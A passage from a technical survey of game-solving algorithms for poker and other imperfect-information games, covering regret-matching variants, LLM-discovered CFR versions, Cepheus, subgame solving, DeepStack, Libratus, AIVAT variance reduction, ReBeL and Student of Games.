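*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) traced the problem to small regret totals. If a player's totals are 1 and 1, an extra regret of 1 for the first action raises its probability from 50% to 67%. If they are 100 and 100, the same regret raises it only to 50.2%. In the predictive method the totals can shrink, so the strategy jumps around and the opponent's predictions go wrong. Earlier fixes had a parameter that needed tuning, according to *IR-PRM+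 with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026). Zhang and colleagues instead subtract the same amount from every predicted total, choosing the amount so that the overall size of the totals never falls. After T rounds, the error of the average strategy shrinks in proportion to 1/T, while the ordinary predictive method can be as slow as 1/√T. An error ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many rounds, instead of up to a hundred times as many. On benchmark games, the new method did at least as well as the predictive one.

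They also saw the current strategy converge quickly but did not prove why. In *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, Li and Huang (2026) proved that it converges to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game. Near a unique equilibrium, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round if the totals have grown large enough. This condition held in all 184 random games where they could measure it. The method calculates payoffs twice per round. Li and Huang's later paper, *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026), obtained similar rates with one calculation.

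These proofs apply to games with a single simultaneous choice, but poker has many choices in sequence. Zhang and colleagues prove a weaker result for CFR itself, that the best of the first T strategies comes within about 1/√T of equilibrium. This result requires an equilibrium in which every action has some chance of being played. Even Kuhn poker has no such equilibrium, because a player should never fold a king. Programmers often use the current strategy anyway. For example, Obscuro, the Fog of War chess program that Zhang and Sandholm built, runs predictive CFR+ on a game tree that it expands as it goes, as growing-tree CFR does, and keeps only the current strategy.

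### Variants written by a language model

Discounting, weighting and prediction can be combined in so many ways that Google DeepMind had a language model search through them. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from CFR+, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite how the algorithm accumulates regrets, turns them into a strategy, and averages its strategies. They scored each version by the exploitability of the strategies it produced in four small games.

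The winner, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games after 1,000 rounds, in comparison with seven methods designed by people, and was in the top three on the others. Fourteen of the games had played no part in the search. But the program was complicated, and some of its parts helped mainly on the four games used to develop it. Li and colleagues removed parts one at a time and found three that mattered everywhere:

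- The average ignores the first 500 rounds completely. Without this delay, exploitability on the new games was typically about 100 times higher.
- Negative totals shrink by a factor of between two and three in every round, while positive totals barely change after the first few dozen. Removing this made exploitability about 12 times higher.
- The strategy depends on a prediction of the next regrets, and the program raises the predicted totals to the power 1.5 before turning them into probabilities. Removing the prediction made exploitability about eight times higher.

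A version with only these parts, WOP-CFR, had about a quarter less exploitability than VAD-CFR on the new games but was about six times worse on the original four. Researchers already knew most of the ingredients, and the search combined them and set them to unusual values. There is no proof that either method converges. The largest test game had fewer than 350,000 information sets. The 500-round delay takes up half of a 1,000-round run, so it probably needs adjusting for runs of other lengths.

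### Cepheus

CFR+ was used most famously in Cepheus, a program that Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in January 2015 in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*. Heads-up limit hold'em is Texas hold'em for two players with fixed bet sizes and a limit on the number of raises. It was the first imperfect-information game that people play competitively to be essentially solved, and it was about a thousand times larger than any imperfect-information game solved before.

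The full game has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets, or 1.38 × 10^13 after merging hands that differ only in their suits. Storing the regrets and the average strategy for the merged sets would take 262 terabytes. Tammelin and colleagues reduced this to 10.9 terabytes by rounding the values to integers and sorting similar hands next to each other. A program could then predict each value from its neighbours and store only the small errors, which compress well.

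The researchers divided the game after the second round of cards and betting into 110,565 parts and spread them over 199 computers, while one more handled the beginning of the game. Each pass through the game took about an hour. They stopped after 1,579 passes, which took 68.5 days and 900 years of processor time. They had planned to use the average strategy, but they used the current strategy instead because it turned out to be less exploitable. The current strategy came with no guarantee, but they could calculate its exploitability directly by working out the best response to it.

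A perfect opponent would win an expected 0.986 mbb/hand against Cepheus, less than a thousandth of a big blind. Bowling and colleagues call a game essentially solved when a lifetime of play could not reliably distinguish the strategy from a perfect one. Their hypothetical opponent always makes the best possible response and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The standard deviation is about 5 big blinds for a single hand, and so about 0.64 mbb/hand for the average over 61 million hands. An opponent with an expected win of 1 mbb/hand would therefore still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finishing behind. Cepheus is just below that threshold.

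The calculation also showed that the game is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/hand to the dealer. It supported some of players' advice and contradicted other parts. As many experts recommend, Cepheus almost never begins by just calling as the dealer (0.06% of the time). But when it is not the dealer, it plays many weak hands that most people fold, and as the dealer it hardly ever makes the last permitted raise before the first shared cards appear, even with two aces.

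In the two years after the announcement, website visitors played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus, which won 169.9 mbb/hand. Many gave up before finishing a match, so Bowling and colleagues also looked at the 821 accounts with at least 500 hands. They ranked the accounts on half of their hands and measured results on the other half to avoid mistaking luck for skill. Cepheus still won 87 mbb/hand against the top fifth of these accounts, more than the 50 that professionals often aim to win from weaker players.

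Matches against older programs from the University of Alberta showed that match results are a poor measure of exploitability. Polaris had narrowly beaten professionals in 2008, and Hyperborean was the university's entry in an annual computer competition.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/hand) | Average loss to Cepheus (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
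| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than Polaris did, although a perfect opponent could win nearly twice as much from it as from Polaris. Its method solved a more detailed simplification of poker in separate pieces, with no guarantee that the pieces would fit together. Detecting its loss to Cepheus takes a great many hands, because even after 100,000 ordinary hands the margin of error would be 31 mbb/hand, larger than the loss of any program in the table.

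## How did programs come to beat professionals at two-player no-limit poker?

Cepheus solved two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet. In the more popular no-limit version, a player may bet any whole number of chips up to everything they have left, which makes the game far too large for the method that produced Cepheus. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in the paper that introduced their program Libratus, say the no-limit game has about 10^161 decision points, against about 10^13 for the limit game. Cepheus took about an hour for each pass through the limit game, so at the same speed one pass through the no-limit game would take some 10^148 hours.

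No-limit poker has too many betting sequences for a program to count the decision points by walking through each one. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counts them using the fact that a player's options within a betting round depend on only three things: the chips left, the size of the bet to answer, and whether the player may still check. If n betting sequences lead to one combination of these, each legal action there adds n to the count for the combination that follows. A program can't use the same shortcut to play, because two sequences that lead to the same combination can reveal different things about a player's cards.

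Researchers use a form of the game in which both players start every hand with 200 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). There are four rounds of betting, the first before any shared cards are dealt and the others once three, four and five shared cards are face up.

### Playing a smaller game instead

For more than a decade, the best programs solved a smaller version of the game, called an abstraction, and used its solution, called a blueprint, to play the real one. Card abstraction, which limit programs had also used, groups similar hands, so a flush topped by a king might share its strategy with one topped by a queen. For the Libratus blueprint, an algorithm sorted the 55 million possible holdings in the third round into 2.5 million groups, and the 2.4 billion in the fourth round into 1.25 million. Action abstraction allows only a few bet sizes, such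 as half the pot, the whole pot and all remaining chips. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) estimate in *DeepStack* that the two together reduce the game to about 10^14 situations, few enough for a program to handle with CFR.

Opponents do not have to keep to the list. A program that has prepared for a bet of $100 and faces one of $101 can treat the two as the same, which costs little. A bet that falls midway between two listed sizes is harder. The leading method chooses between the neighbouring sizes at random, with odds that depend on where the bet lies. If the neighbours are A and B, as fractions of the pot, the odds are even at

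(A + B + 2AB)/(A + B + 2).

For half the pot and the whole pot this gives 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71 of the pot. Programmers call this action translation. After translating a bet, the program follows a strategy made for a different pot size.

In 2015 Claudico, an abstraction-based program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by 91 mbb/hand, a huge margin by professional standards. One of its faults came from the common practice of dropping any action with a very low probability. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a program that opens by calling 6% of the time with bad cards and 4% of the time with good ones. An opponent learns little from such a call. But if the program drops every action below 5%, it calls only with bad cards, and an opponent can infer from the call that its cards are bad.

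### How much these programs could lose

Cepheus's designers computed a true best response in the limit game, but nobody can do this in the no-limit game. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a simpler opponent, called local best response. It requires the probability that the tested program would take each action with any cards. After each action, it uses these probabilities to update how likely the program is to hold each possible pair of cards. It then looks one action ahead, assuming that the program either folds at once or that both players check and call to the end.

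Suppose the pot is 10 and the local best response has cards that beat a quarter of what the program might hold. Checking is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. If it bets 10 instead, the program folds the weaker half of its holdings, and the cards beat only a fifth of the other half. The bet is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 3,

so it bets. Local best response plays ordinary legal poker, so it cannot win more on average than a true best response would. Whatever it wins is therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

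Lisý and Bowling tested two older programs from the University of Alberta and the programs that came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, Slumbot and Act1.

| Program | Most that local best response won (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| Folding every hand | 750 |

All four programs would have lost far less to this opponent by folding every hand. In the competition, the top three had finished less than 24 mbb/hand apart, and Slumbot had placed ahead of Act1, which was less exploitable.

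Most of the losses came from grouping cards. Local best response won its 4,020 against Slumbot using only pot-sized and all-in bets, which these programs nearly always include, so translation played little part. To isolate the effect of the bets, Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that grouped no cards but knew only those two bet sizes. It took about 14 years of processor time to compute and filled nearly two terabytes. As long as the opponent kept to the two sizes, even a true best response could win only 90 mbb/hand from it. With 56 betting options in the last two rounds, local best response won 2,403. Random translation reduced this only to 1,981. Computing limits forced a choice between detailed cards and detailed bets, and a program that lacked either could lose heavily.

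### Solving the rest of the hand again

A program can avoid much of this loss by using the blueprint only for the early rounds. Once it reaches a later round, it solves the rest of the hand again in more detail. This part of the game, called a subgame, contains every way the hand could continue from the bets made and shared cards dealt so far, with every pair of private cards that either player might have.

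The most obvious approach, called unsafe subgame solving, is to assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, work out how likely each holding is, and solve the subgame from there. This goes wrong because, as Coin Toss showed, the opponent may have been playing differently. Suppose the opponent has either a strong holding, which wins 3 on average under the blueprint, or a weak one, which loses 2. A new strategy that calls more often would let the strong holding win 5 and make the weak one lose 4. If the opponent has the weak holding nine times in ten, as the blueprint predicts, the new strategy looks better because it lowers the opponent's average from −1.5 to −3.1. But an opponent who learns of the change can stop reaching the subgame with the weak holding and win an average of 5 with the strong one.

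Safe subgame solving adds one extra choice at the start of the subgame:

1. Deal the opponent a holding at random. The odds reflect the cards and the program's own earlier play, but not the opponent's earlier choices.
2. Let the opponent either play on or leave with a fixed payment, equal to what the blueprint already allowed that holding to earn.
3. Solve this enlarged game and keep only the program's half of the solution.

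Suppose the odds in step 1 of the example are even. If the program uses the strategy that calls more often, the opponent plays on with the strong holding for 5 and takes the −2 with the weak one, averaging 1.5. If the program keeps to the blueprint, the opponent averages only 0.5, so the solver rejects the new strategy. The opponent can always get 0.5 by taking the payments, and the program can always hold the average to 0.5 by keeping to the blueprint, so the opponent averages exactly 0.5 in any solution. No holding can therefore earn more by playing on than it would under the blueprint, and the program's exploitability cannot rise.

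The guarantee is conservative because the blueprint is one of the solutions, so the method may change nothing. One of two ways Brown and Sandholm loosened it was to raise the payment for hands that the opponent could have only after an earlier mistake. For example, a player should immediately fold a seven and a two of different suits, usually considered the worst starting hand. The program can let such a hand earn slightly more in the subgame, as long as reaching the subgame remains a mistake, and so defend better against hands the opponent is likely to have.

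They also replace the worst-case payment with an estimate of what the holding would earn if both players played well. A poor strategy can still give a good estimate. In one two-round game, they solved an abstraction 0.02% of the full game's size. A perfect opponent could win 112 mbb/hand against the resulting strategy for the first player and 21 against the one for the second player, but the estimate of the second player's average winnings was 35, close to the true figure of 37. If no estimate is wrong by more than Δ, the final strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames. However, it can now be more exploitable than the blueprint itself.

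Brown and Sandholm compared unsafe and safe solving in games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. In a small two-round game, unsafe solving cut exploitability about sixteenfold, compared with fourfold for safe solving. In a larger two-round game, unsafe solving raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb/hand, while safe solving lowered it to about 10. In a three-round game, unsafe solving lowered it from 346 to 79 mbb/hand and safe solving lowered it to 73.

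The same technique replaces translation. When the opponent makes a bet that is not on the list, the program adds that bet to the game and solves the subgame that follows, repeating this after each new unlisted bet. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving. They tested it in a game that allowed bets of half, three quarters and the full pot, but left the three-quarter bet off the program's list. Translation was exploitable for 1,465 mbb/hand, while nested safe solving was exploitable for 119.

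Two teams built programs around these ideas at almost the same time. DeepStack came from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, and Libratus from Carnegie Mellon.

### DeepStack

DeepStack has no blueprint. Moravčík and colleagues have it solve a new subgame every time it must act, which they call continual re-solving. Between decisions it stores only two lists. One gives the probability that DeepStack itself would have each pair of cards, judging by its own actions so far, and players call this its range. The other gives, for each pair that the opponent might have, a limit on what that pair may earn. At each decision it

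1. sets up the remaining game from the actual pot and shared cards, with the stored limits as the payments that the opponent may take;
2. solves that game, considering only a fold, a call, two or three bet sizes and a bet of all its chips;
3. picks an action at random with the computed probabilities, then discards the strategy;
4. updates the lists, using the new solution to adjust its own range and replace the opponent's limits.

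When a shared card appears, DeepStack takes the limits computed for that card and rules out hands that the card makes impossible. When the opponent acts, DeepStack leaves the limits and the possible hands unchanged, so it never has to match the opponent's bet to one on a list.

In the first two rounds of betting, solving to the end of the hand would take far too long, so DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the current round and uses neural networks to estimate the value of later play. Because the value of a poker position depends on what each player is likely to hold, the networks take as input the pot, the shared cards and both players' ranges (the probability of each possible holding), and return a value for every holding of each player. The ranges change on each pass of the solver, so it has to run the network again every time.

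Moravčík and colleagues trained the main networks on random situations they had already solved. They first solved ten million situations from the third round, which took more than 175 years of processor time. They then solved one million from the second round, using the third-round network instead of solving the rest of the hand, which took half a year of graphics processor time. During play, DeepStack ran on a single consumer graphics card and took an average of three seconds per action.

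They also proved that if the networks' errors stay below ε and the solver makes T passes, exploitability stays below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ depend only on the game. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover the program that played, because that program considered only a few bet sizes.

### Libratus

Libratus has a blueprint, computed with a sampling form of CFR. The program usually skipped actions with very negative regret, which made the computation about three times faster. For the first two rounds, the blueprint does not group similar holdings and includes many bet sizes, and Libratus normally plays directly from it. From the third round on, Libratus uses nested subgame solving and treats every holding separately. It also scales its bet sizes up or down by a random amount of up to 8% for each hand, so that opponents have to keep adjusting.

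Libratus uses an unsafe method for its first solution in the third round, because safe solving there would have required the blueprint to store an extra value for each information set, making it about 50 times larger. It uses the safe method in every later subgame.

Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus with and without nested subgame solving against Baby Tartanian8, the program that had won the 2016 competition. The blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 mbb/hand (95% confidence interval). With nested subgame solving, Libratus won by 63 ± 28 mbb/hand, so nearly all its advantage over the previous champion came from computation during play.

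In the first two rounds, Libratus still rounded unlisted bets to sizes on its list, and the professionals looked for sizes that it handled badly. Each night the system found the widest and most used gaps between its listed sizes, computed responses to three new first-round bets, and added those that were ready by morning. It used only the sizes of the opponents' bets, not their cards or habits, and most of the new responses were approximate equilibrium play rather than counters to these professionals. By the end of the match, Libratus played about half of its hands using strategies from this overnight work.

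### How many hands does it take to show an edge?

Luck makes it hard to tell from poker results which player is better. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, had two copies of a no-limit program play each other for a million hands. The result of a single hand had a standard deviation of 13 big blinds, compared with about 5 in limit poker. Even after 80,000 hands, Claudico's defeat was only on the edge of statistical significance.

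A strong professional wins about 5 bb/100, or 50 mbb/hand, which is 0.05 big blinds per hand. If the standard deviation is σ, the average over n hands has a margin of error of 1.96σ/√n at the usual 95% level. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n = (1.96 × 13/0.05)² ≈ 260,000 hands.

At the pace of the Libratus match, where four people played 120,000 hands in 20 days, this would take about six weeks. That is a minimum, because a program whose true edge was exactly 5 bb/100 would pass the test only half the time. For it to pass four times in five, the match would need about twice as many hands.

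AIVAT, which Burch and colleagues introduced, removes much of the luck from the score. Suppose that, by a rough estimate, a hand is worth 2 big blinds to a program before the last card, and that the card will make it worth either 8 or −4 with equal probability. If the good card comes, AIVAT subtracts 6 from the final result, and if the bad one comes, it adds 6. These corrections average zero even if the estimates are wrong, because each one is the expected estimate minus the estimate after the card is dealt. AIVAT applies the same correction to the program's own random choices, whose probabilities it knows. It also averages the result over all the cards the program might have held while acting the same way, because the opponent, who could not see them, would have done the same.

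The adjusted score is therefore unbiased, and better estimates only make it more precise. In the experiment by Burch and colleagues, the standard deviation fell from 13 big blinds to 4, and the number of hands needed falls from 260,000 to about 25,000. DeepStack's match used deeper stacks than that experiment, and its published margins of error imply an even bigger difference:

| Results | Standard deviation per hand (big blinds) | Hands for a 5 bb/100 edge |
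|---|---|---|
| Self-play, 100 big blinds each, chips won | 13 | 260,000 |
| The same, with AIVAT | 4 | 25,000 |
| DeepStack's match, 200 big blinds each, chips won | 24 | 870,000 |
| The same, with AIVAT | 4.3 | 29,000 |

Kim and Sandholm (2026) showed in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that AIVAT can produce almost any result if someone chooses its value estimates after seeing the hands. They used 10,000 published hands played by Pluribus, a six-player poker program, and its professional opponents. Estimates tuned to reduce the variance made every player appear to win about 2,000 mbb/hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Other estimates seemed to prove that a given player had won, or that the same player had lost. The estimates must therefore be fixed in advance, as they were for DeepStack, whose own networks supplied them. Kim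 and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands where the estimates are uncertain. This reduces the number of hands needed by up to 43%, but it can introduce some bias.

### The two matches

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit 33 professionals from 17 countries to play DeepStack in November and December 2016. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands online, but only 11 finished. DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/hand in chips and 486 ± 40 after AIVAT. It beat ten of the 11 finishers by a statistically significant margin and was ahead of the other by 70 ± 119.

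That player, Martin Sturc, actually won chips from DeepStack at a rate of 515 mbb/hand, but with a margin of error of 575. By the AIVAT estimate, his winnings were due to luck.

In January 2017, Libratus played four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. The organisers split the players into pairs, and the cards one player received against Libratus went to Libratus against his partner. If all the chips went in before the last card, the organisers divided the pot according to the average result over the possible remaining cards. Libratus beat each of the four and won by 147 mbb/hand overall.

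| | DeepStack | Libratus |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared in advance | networks that estimate the value of each holding | a blueprint for the whole game |
| First two rounds | solved anew at each decision | mostly the blueprint, with gaps filled overnight |
| Last two rounds | solved anew at each decision | solved anew after each bet |
| Computation | over 175 processor-years and half a graphics-processor-year for the main networks; one graphics card in play | about 12 million core-hours (1,400 processor-years) on a supercomputer, including experiments and play |
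| Opponents | 33 professionals | 4 specialists |
| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 |
| Win rate (mbb/hand) | 486 after AIVAT | 147 |
| Significance | over 20 standard deviations from zero (4 without AIVAT) | p = 0.0002 |
| Prizes | C$8,750, shared by the top three | US$200,000, shared by all four |

The win rates do not show that DeepStack was the stronger program, since the two faced different people under different conditions.

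### How far can the results be trusted?

DeepStack's opponents had little reason to play their best. Only the top three of 33 earned a prize, the largest was C$5,000, and two thirds of the entrants quit before finishing. Players could also play up to four games at once. Brown and Sandholm add that these professionals did not specialise in the two-player game, and that DeepStack had never beaten the leading earlier programs in a match. DeepStack still won by 394 mbb/hand against the players who finished, so the dropouts do not explain its victory. But the result is weak evidence of how it would have done against Libratus's opponents.

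The incentives in the Libratus match were stronger but slightly odd. Each of the four professionals received US$20,000 regardless of results, and they divided the other $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of them. They were therefore paid for outscoring each other, which they could do only by playing better against Libratus. The organisers otherwise favoured the humans. The professionals chose the schedule, took as long as they liked over each decision, and could cancel a hand if they clicked the wrong button. Every evening they saw all of that day's hands, including the cards Libratus had folded, and analysed them with software and outside helpers. They coordinated their search for weaknesses, each trying different bet sizes.

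The significance figure for Libratus assumes that the hands were independent, which is not quite true because both sides changed their play during the match. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge this but argue that winning by 147 mbb/hand over 120,000 hands is a clear victory regardless. DeepStack's overall result is convincing, but many of its results against individual players are not, and one player completed only seven hands.

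A harder problem is that neither team could measure exploitability in the full game. Moravčík and colleagues tested DeepStack against local best response, which lost by more than 350 mbb/hand in every setting they tried. DeepStack did much better on this test than older programs had, but the result does not show that it is close to equilibrium. Local best response also lost, by 536 mbb/hand, to the program with ungrouped cards when it used only that program's two bet sizes, although a true best response with the same sizes would have won 90. Local best response can therefore prove that a program has a weakness, but its failure to win proves very little. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated search might find flaws in DeepStack.

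The evidence for Libratus comes from exact measurements in small games and from 20 days in which four experts looked for weaknesses and found none that made up for their losses. The theory does not fully cover Libratus either, because of the unsafe solution at the start of the third round and the rounding in the first two. Both programs won by clear margins, but it is unknown how much a perfect opponent could win from them.

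### GTO Wizard AI and Slumbot

Solving during play has since become standard for strong no-limit programs. The Annual Computer Poker Competition ended in 2018, partly because its limits on computation did not suit such programs. Its last champion, Slumbot, still played from a precomputed abstraction. Slumbot was a later version of the program that Lisý and Bowling had tested. Its author, Eric Jackson, opened it to the public in 2021, and it became the usual opponent for new programs.

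In 2022 GTO Wizard AI, from a company that sells poker training tools, beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 (194 mbb/hand) over 150,000 hands. That is nearly four times a strong professional's win rate. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) explain in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that the program learned by self-play over hundreds of millions of hands and combines neural networks with real-time equilibrium-finding, for any bet size and any number of chips. DeepStack and Libratus had played only with 200 big blinds per player.

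Provost and colleagues describe the program's exploitability as close to zero, which a match against Slumbot cannot establish. In March 2026 they opened the program to other researchers as a standard opponent, with AIVAT built in, and used it to score language models. They point out that playing against this type of opponent reveals only some mistakes. The program does not adapt to the other player, so someone who bluffs too often loses nothing against it if they bluff with the right cards.

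## Can one method play both chess and poker?

In the late 2010s the strongest chess and poker programs had little in common. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and it searched before every move. A neural network estimated the value of the positions where the search stopped. The results of the games improved the network, which in turn improved the search. The poker programs DeepStack and Libratus also searched while playing people, but they did not learn through this loop. DeepStack trained its value networks on random situations, and Libratus relied on a blueprint. AlphaZero's loop needs every position to have a value of its own, and Coin Toss showed that positions in games with hidden information do not have one.

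### A referee who holds the cards

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win counts double if either player shows scissors. In equilibrium, each player shows rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and every action earns 0 on average. A search that looks one move ahead therefore finds three zeros, which give no basis for choosing 40-40-20 over any other mixture. The zeros don't reflect that what an action earns depends on how often the player takes it.

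Their solution is to describe the game differently. In a modified version of Kuhn's three-card poker, for example, a referee holds the cards and the players cannot see even their own. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each action for every card they might have. The referee checks the real card, picks an action with the announced probabilities and declares it. Suppose player 1 announces "always bet with the king, bet with the jack a third of the time, never bet with the queen", and the referee declares a bet. Both players can work out that player 1 has the king with probability 3/4 and the jack with probability 1/4. The probabilities for player 2's card also change, to 3/8 for the jack, 1/2 for the queen and 1/8 for the king, because the two players cannot have the same card.

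A public belief state consists of what everyone has seen (here, a bet) and these two lists of probabilities. Both players know the same things in the referee's game, so it has perfect information, like chess. It is strategically identical to the original game if each player knows the other's strategy, which game theorists usually assume when they look for an equilibrium.

In this state, player 2 should call with the king and fold the jack, and does equally well either way with the queen. Player 1 then wins 5/8 of a unit on average. If player 1 had instead announced a bet with every jack and every king, player 2 would call with the queen too, and player 1 would lose 1/4 of a unit on average. Player 1 bets in both cases, so a network that receives only the betting has no correct value to learn. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) adds that giving the network a private card does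 not help, because the opponent cannot respond to a card they do not see.

In two-player zero-sum games, every public belief state has exactly one value. Chess has no hidden information, so the probabilities are trivial and the state is just the position. But, as the Coin Toss example showed, a unique value does not determine how to play.

If two players each hold one card from a 52-card deck, a public belief state contains 104 probabilities, and a single move in the referee's game consists of 156, one for each of three actions with each card. A program cannot try out such moves one by one as it would in chess. In two-player zero-sum games, however, the problem is convex, so a method that improves its strategy in small steps, such as CFR, will not get stuck at a poor solution.

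### ReBeL

ReBeL, short for Recursive Belief-based Learning, is the program that Brown and colleagues built on this idea. It trains as follows.

1. Start from a public belief state and build the game tree a few moves ahead. In poker, the tree ends with the current betting round.
2. Run CFR on this tree. In each CFR round, use a neural network, as DeepStack did, to estimate what every private hand is worth at the points where the tree stops, given the beliefs that follow from that round's strategies.
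3. Average the resulting values for the starting state over all rounds, and store them as a training example for the network.
4. Pick one CFR round at random and follow its strategies to the edge of the tree, with one player sometimes acting at random for variety. Return to step 1 from there.

The network's estimates are useless at first. But search trees near the end of the game reach the final payoffs without needing the network, so their values are accurate from the start. Accuracy then spreads to earlier situations.

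Learning from self-play was essential. Brown and colleagues tested this on a shortened form of no-limit hold'em in which real decisions begin in the third betting round. A network trained by self-play was about as hard to exploit as the strategy produced by 125 passes of CFR through the whole game, while one trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful. They compare training on random beliefs to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random. DeepStack made such training work only by using hand-written rules to generate realistic poker situations.

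In a real match, opponents do not announce their strategies, so the true beliefs are unknown. In the rock-paper-scissors example, CFR might compute a strategy for player 1 that shows rock 40.01% of the time and paper 39.99%. A player 2 who trusts these numbers will always show paper, and player 1 can exploit this by always showing scissors. ReBeL avoids the problem by playing as it trains. It stops at a random CFR round, plays that round's strategy and assumes the opponent does the same. It may always show rock after one search, but over many searches it will show rock about 40% of the time. An opponent who knows the method cannot predict which round it will pick. Brown and colleagues proved that this gives an approximate equilibrium if the value network is accurate, without the extra limits that safe subgame solving needs.

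For two-player no-limit hold'em, the network takes in eight numbers plus 2,652 probabilities, one for each of the 1,326 possible hands of each player. Unlike earlier programs, ReBeL does not group hands, though it still considers only a few bet sizes. Ninety machines, each with eight graphics processors, generated the training data.

ReBeL played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had lost the least of the four professionals in the Libratus match. It won 165 ± 69 mbb/hand after AIVAT (± one standard error). The win is statistically significant, but the true figure could plausibly be from 30 to 300. Kim had lost 29 ± 78 to Libratus, so the results are too imprecise to show which program did better against him. Against Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 computer champion, ReBeL won only 9 ± 4 mbb/hand, about a seventh of what Libratus had won. ReBeL took at most five seconds per decision.

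The proofs do not quite cover the program that played these matches. They apply to CFR as described in step 2, which uses beliefs from the current strategies. The poker program used a modified form of CFR, with beliefs from the average strategies, that nobody had proved correct. A version of ReBeL trained with the proven method lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 ± 3 mbb/hand.

Later work greatly reduced the computation this type of search needs. *RL-CFR* (2024) kept ReBeL's training method and added a way to learn which bet sizes to consider. *Efficient Online Pruning and Abstraction for Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games* (Li and Huang, 2025) used neural networks to estimate the highest and lowest value of each action. If an action's best case is worse than another's worst case, the program drops it before the search begins, which can reduce the computation up to a hundredfold. *Real-Time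 Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) combined this with a faster way of training the value network and ran each CFR round on several processors at once. A round on a tree with over a billion positions took about 50 milliseconds on one desktop machine, so the program can complete many rounds in a decision of a few seconds.

### Student of Games

In principle, ReBeL can also play chess, where it reduces to something like AlphaZero, but Brown and colleagues tested it only on poker and the bidding game Liar's Dice. Its search builds the tree to a fixed depth, which suits short betting rounds better than chess, where the tree grows quickly and most moves are not worth examining. DeepMind tested Student of Games on both kinds of game. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues first described it in 2021 and published it in Science Advances in 2023.

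Its search, growing-tree CFR, starts with a small tree and alternates between two phases. In the first, it runs CFR on the current tree, with a network estimating values at the edge. In the second, it samples a hidden state from the beliefs and walks down the tree from there. It chooses actions by giving half the weight to CFR's current average strategy and half to a rule from AlphaZero's family of programs, which favours actions that look good or that the search has rarely tried. When the walk leaves the tree, the program adds the new public state. In chess and Go it adds only the most promising move, because one good move is enough, but in games with hidden information it adds every action, because the best strategy may mix several.

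The program trains by what Schmid and colleagues call sound self-play. Each search uses limits like DeepStack's to stay consistent with earlier searches in the same game. The network learns from game results and from situations that the search encountered, which a separate search solves more carefully. Solving them produces further situations to solve. ReBeL's guarantee requires the same search in training and in play, but Student of Games can search much more deeply when it plays, as AlphaZero does. For chess, it trained with 400 simulations (walks down the tree) per move and played with up to 60,000.

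Schmid and colleagues proved that its exploitability is at most

(5D + 2)(Fε + NU√(A/T)),

where D is the number of times the program searches again during a game, F the number of states at the edge of the tree, and ε the network's error. N measures the size of the tree's interior, U is the largest possible difference in value between strategies, A the largest number of actions and T the number of search rounds. More search shrinks the second term, but only a better network reduces the first. The bound grows in proportion to the length of the game.

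They also checked the theory on Leduc hold'em, where exploitability is easy to calculate, and found that exploitability fell with more training and more search. Sampling search with shared statistics for each information set, the earlier fix for strategy fusion, had an exploitability of 465 mbb/hand at its best setting.

### Results in four games

The table gives the result against the strongest opponent in each game. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the score between them.

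| Game | Opponent | Result for Student of Games |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | AlphaZero, same number of simulations | 172 Elo points behind |
| Go | AlphaZero, same number of simulations | 1,169 Elo points behind |
| Two-player no-limit hold'em | Slumbot | won 7 ± 3 mbb/hand |
| Scotland Yard | PimBot | won 55% of games |

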